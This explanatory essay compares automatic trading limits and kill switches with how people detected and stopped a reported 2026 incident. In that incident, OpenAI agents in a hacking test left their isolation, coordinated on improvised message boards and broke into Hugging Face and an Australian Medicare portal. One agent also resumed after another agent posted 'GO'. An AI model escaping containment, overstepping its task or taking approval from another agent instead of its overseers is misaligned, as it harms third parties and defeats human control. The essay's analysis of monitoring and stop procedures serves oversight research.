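The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) organised a review by national regulators in 2024, after a mistaken Citigroup order caused a brief crash in Nordic shares in May 2022. ESMA concluded, less favourably, that most firms had pre-trade controls but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

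In February 2026, ESMA followed up with non-binding guidance for supervisors, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. It distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. A limit that the trading desk can lift by itself does not count as a hard block. ESMA also recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as entering the order again, whereas Citigroup's trader could dismiss 711 warnings without reading most of them.

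The briefing also excludes routers that only choose where to send an order, but it counts a router that slices orders as algorithmic trading, so Knight's SMARS would have been covered. A firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order before it goes out because, in ESMA's view, software has still determined part of the order. The firm must therefore have automatic limits even with this approval step, which makes sense because a person approving many orders would have little time for each.

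### Nearly 1,300 halts in one morning

Automatic stops can cause trouble when many are triggered at once. On 24 August 2015, US shares fell sharply at the open after heavy losses in China. Under rules adopted after the Flash Crash, trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds. That day exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in more than 470 shares and funds.

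Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they hold. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of its shares by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When some of the shares had not opened or had stopped trading, traders could not work out what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a loss, so many withdrew. Some funds then fell much further than their holdings, which triggered more pauses. If a fund reopened at too low a price, the software set the new band around that price, and the recovery could trigger another pause.

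In the Flash Crash, a single five-second pause seems to have helped. In August 2015, each pause followed its rule, but hundreds of them together made it harder to price everything else. Nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without them. The problem was serious enough that an SEC advisory committee discussed how to refine the controls (SEC, 2016), and exchanges later changed how they reopen a paused share.

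Kill switches at brokers could interact in the same way. On a very busy morning, rate limits might disconnect several healthy market makers at once, when investors most needed someone to trade with. This risk is the best argument for Steinberg's caution, but it applies mainly to limits that respond to market conditions such as prices, volumes and order rates. An output check fires only when a router has sent more than its customers ordered, so a busy market alone should not trigger it at many firms at once.

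### Limits, restarts and unforeseen faults

People still have to choose the limits before they know what will go wrong. A low limit interrupts customers and tempts staff to override it, while a high one lets losses build up. ESMA wants trading, risk and compliance staff to set limits together, because traders know what normal activity looks like but also have a reason to prefer loose limits. Someone then has to connect the limit to the system. Knight had chosen a suitably low limit for the 33 Account but had not connected it.

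People are better suited to restarting a system than to stopping it. When a system has shut itself down and needs a designated person's approval to resume, that person makes one decision rather than thousands a second, and has more time to make it. If all of Knight had been halted, even a 40-minute search for the fault would have cost only about $480,000 in revenue, although some customers might have left for good.

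An automatic limit also makes a wrong repair less dangerous. If Knight had reconnected SMARS with an output check in place after its mistaken rollback, the check would have blocked the surplus orders again, and staff would have learned within seconds that the old software was at fault. This works only if nobody raises or disables the limit to get the system running again.

After trading stops, the firm still has to deal with the shares it bought by mistake. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for managing outstanding orders and positions when a system is down, but no limit can determine whether to sell at once or wait. Everbright's staff made that kind of decision badly in 2013 and cost their firm more than the original fault did.

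Some faults are hard for any limit to catch. In October 2011, for example, Knight's market-making desk based quotes on test data. An output check on SMARS would not have helped, and a rate limit would probably not have triggered if the quotes came at an ordinary pace. A limit on the desk's losses might have stopped the quoting eventually. Until then, Knight depended on someone noticing that the prices made no sense and having the authority to switch the system off.

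## Human response to fast-acting AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program in which a model uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's staff took nine days to connect the break-in with their own agents, although colleagues had seen related behaviour weeks earlier. Knight's staff had noticed the trading fault within five minutes of the market opening but were slow to stop it.

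### Warning signs from May to July

Most of the timeline comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without open internet access.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents on the internet when they should not have been. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board. Detection and attribution had both worked, but the response ended when the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

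OpenAI does not explain the advice. A test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have thought the alert was a side effect of the test. But an unnecessary stop would have done much less harm than at Knight, because it would mainly have delayed some research.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal software service, a second alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken control of the service. The responders took it offline that day, rebuilt it and tightened access. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

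The restart resembles Knight's rollback in that staff put a system back to work before they understood what had gone wrong. They had fixed a security hole, but agents were still looking for others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. The team that had seen the board in May could have told them.

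### Fifty-eight hours at Hugging Face

The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT company, puts the agents' last recovered action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Detecting the intrusion, deciding what to do and acting therefore took about 58 hours in total.

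Hugging Face detected the intrusion by using AI to link signals from its security tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). By noze's account, several tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had combined them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

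Hugging Face cut the agents off without knowing whose they were, and three days later it still did not know which model had powered them. Like the New York Stock Exchange in 2012, it could protect itself without identifying the cause, but this did not prevent the source from causing trouble elsewhere.

Some of the slowdown may have been unrelated to Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with the research organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. About 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. That is an average of about nine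 a minute, far too many for a person to read carefully.

The volume also slowed the investigators. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused to process the attack data. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face then switched to a Chinese open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

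### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research network. At that point, staff had no reason to connect the activity with Hugging Face.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. According to the technical report, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, by 14:43. They gained full control of an underlying server at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. As at Knight, the damage grew while people investigated a system that was still running.

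OpenAI dates this round of activity against its own network to 13 July, so detection took about six days. That was about 96 percent of the time between the agents' theft of a signing key that morning and when the first runs were stopped, compared with at most 11 percent at Knight.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. By combining their findings, the companies made the connection more firmly than either could have alone.

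OpenAI also had no single router to disconnect. It had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported all work with the responsible family of models shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July. "Stopped" can therefore mean several dates:

| Episode | Noticed | Source identified | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 1 August 2012 | Within 5 minutes of the open | Not published | About 45 minutes after the open |
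| OpenAI's network, from late May 2026 | Late May, then the alert of 27 June | After the June alert | Service offline on 5 July, agents active again by 8 July |
| Hugging Face's network, 11–13 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 13 July |
| OpenAI's network, 13–19 July | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | By 17:37 UTC | First runs from 17:37 UTC, last known model version on 29 July |

These times depend heavily on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response, which was outside their agreed scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong, an online forum, criticised both conditions, and one compared them unfavourably with the National Transportation Safety Board's access and editorial independence. Still, OpenAI published several details that reflect badly on it,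 including the advice of 27 June.

### The Medicare portal and the run of 20 September

OpenAI took longer to discover another incident. Its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The company found out in August, 44 to 74 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after finding out and 84 days after the access.

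The second delay matches none of the four steps, because reporting an incident does not stop a machine. The delay matters when the affected organisation has not noticed anything itself, because it cannot check its records or close the route until someone tells it.

After an incident in a training run on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the run. In the Medicare case, the company had learned of its agents' activity only weeks later. The date of the September incident does not show how many minutes or hours OpenAI took to respond. One faster response is also weak evidence of a lasting improvement, especially since OpenAI by then had strong reasons to watch for such behaviour.

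Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

Knight's failure was easier to notice. The agents moved no public prices and produced no running total of losses, and their individual actions could look like ordinary network traffic. They also acted much more slowly. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, while Knight's router, SMARS, made 1,480 executions a second. People had time to intervene in July 2026, but for most of that time they did not know they needed to.

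### Thirty minutes to prove an alarm false

When the most severe alerts page someone, OpenAI now expects the responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default when responders are unsure, whereas on 27 June the run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it.

If responders had been paged at 12:03 on 19 July, a pause would have followed by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents had read the 956 secrets. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for its monitoring to notify staff, so the pause might not have come until 13:03. But responders would still have needed to know which activity to pause, and the alert did not identify ExploitGym. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by type across the company, so that staff can stop a whole group of runs when they cannot tell which one is responsible.

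A 30-minute deadline would have been far too long at Knight, where half an hour of trading cost between about $200 million and $460 million in the three models of the loss. The deadline suits the agents better because they worked over hours and days, but faster agents would need a shorter one.

The monitors that trigger these pages examine a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task. No such monitors covered the tests in July, but OpenAI claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing about this incident, so a fair test would use one that the designers had not seen.

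Monitoring more agents will also produce more alerts. One commenter on the LessWrong page imagines an employee who handles alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents at once and sees only summaries written by other models. If those models describe another agent's behaviour too favourably, the employee may dismiss a real warning. According to the LessWrong discussion, Wijk and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when one of their analysis agents did not make clear that another agent's action was malicious.

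OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases. It is also working on a way to end tests when paged staff do not respond. These measures resemble the automatic limits in trading but are harder to specify, because a trading limit can count orders or dollars, while a monitor of agents has to judge whether an action falls outside the task.

### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

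A company could instead require a person to approve each action. The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. By default it asks for permission before it runs most commands or changes files, but users can let it proceed without asking.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.) With practice, many people moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop").

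These figures do not show whether users became better or worse at preventing harm. Anthropic counted interruptions without establishing which were necessary, and people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may have trusted it more from the start. Someone watching one agent on a familiar project has a much easier job than OpenAI's staff, who had launched tens of thousands of agents.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. They may have done so out of habit or after careful reading. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. To measure whether approval works, researchers would need to know what share of the harmful requests users rejected.

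A few people could have approved the 17,600 recovered actions, which would have taken about 39 hours at eight seconds each. But nobody knew in advance which agents would cause trouble, so people would have had to check every agent's actions. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents and each had taken only 25 actions, that would have taken more than 1,100 hours, and the agents' actual transcripts were much longer than 25 actions.

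Rejecting an action also does not stop an agent, which can try something else. Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and she quotes Hugging Face on how quickly such agents replace a failed path with a new one. A reviewer who rejected one action would therefore need to recognise when to end the run.

In July, agents took approval from each other. OpenAI describes one agent that had paused because its task did not cover running code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued. An approval step protects people only if the agent cannot accept approval from another machine.

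As a compromise, OpenAI's programming product has a second model review actions that need extra permissions and either block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. People would have fewer requests to read, but they would depend on the reviewing model to choose the right ones.

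### What the EU will require of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and be able to disregard or reverse the system's decisions and halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

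Most of this describes a person on the loop. Article 14 requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this two-person rule.

The Article sets no response time, whereas the EU's trading rules require monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds. A company could give its overseers a working stop button and still take days to notice that it was needed. The general duty to let people detect anomalies addresses that problem, but leaves the makers to decide how to meet it.

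In 2026 the EU delayed Article 14. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have covered OpenAI's July 2026 tests even if it had been in force.
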